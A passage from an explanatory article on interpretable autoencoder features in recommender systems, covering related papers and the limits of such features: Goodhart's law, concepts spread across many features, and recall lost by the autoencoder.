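- Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, deal with models that have separate vectors for users and items, like X's retrieval. Their autoencoder has to preserve how the two kinds of vector interact, because the recommendations depend on it.
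- *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses features to reduce a recommender's bias towards popular items.
- *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) brings interpretable features to generative recommendation, the approach behind OneRec.

Published results from a large live feed are still hard to find, so it's uncertain whether steering that looks good in tests on stored ratings would satisfy people who can react to the new recommendations.

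### What readable features would settle

Readable features would help most with models that pass the same tests for different reasons. An engineer could check whether piano music or cooking was raising a video's score without waiting for someone to make weight-loss videos with piano music. The engineer could also find the users who had the piano feature in their profiles and survey them.

Features would help much less with Goodhart's law. If a platform has left well-being out of its target, even a perfectly readable model would only show how the feed pursues that target. Features also can't settle which of Bob's preferences should count. In a model trained on long-run reward, they might show that it scores a video highly because of what the user will watch afterwards. ELSA and the Amazon model don't provide a test of this because they predict single interactions.

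Some of the most important concepts may not have a clear feature. In the film study, tags for particular people and characters, such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond", had distinctive patterns of activation, while the tag "boring" was spread thinly over many features. "Harmful to someone with an eating disorder" may be spread out in a similar way, because it depends on the viewer as well as the video.

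The features are also an incomplete description of the model. An autoencoder that preserves 97% of a recommender's recall loses the other 3%, and engineers can't tell from that average whose recommendations got worse. If the loss falls mostly on speakers of a minority language, engineers will understand the model least for the people ordinary tests are most likely to miss.
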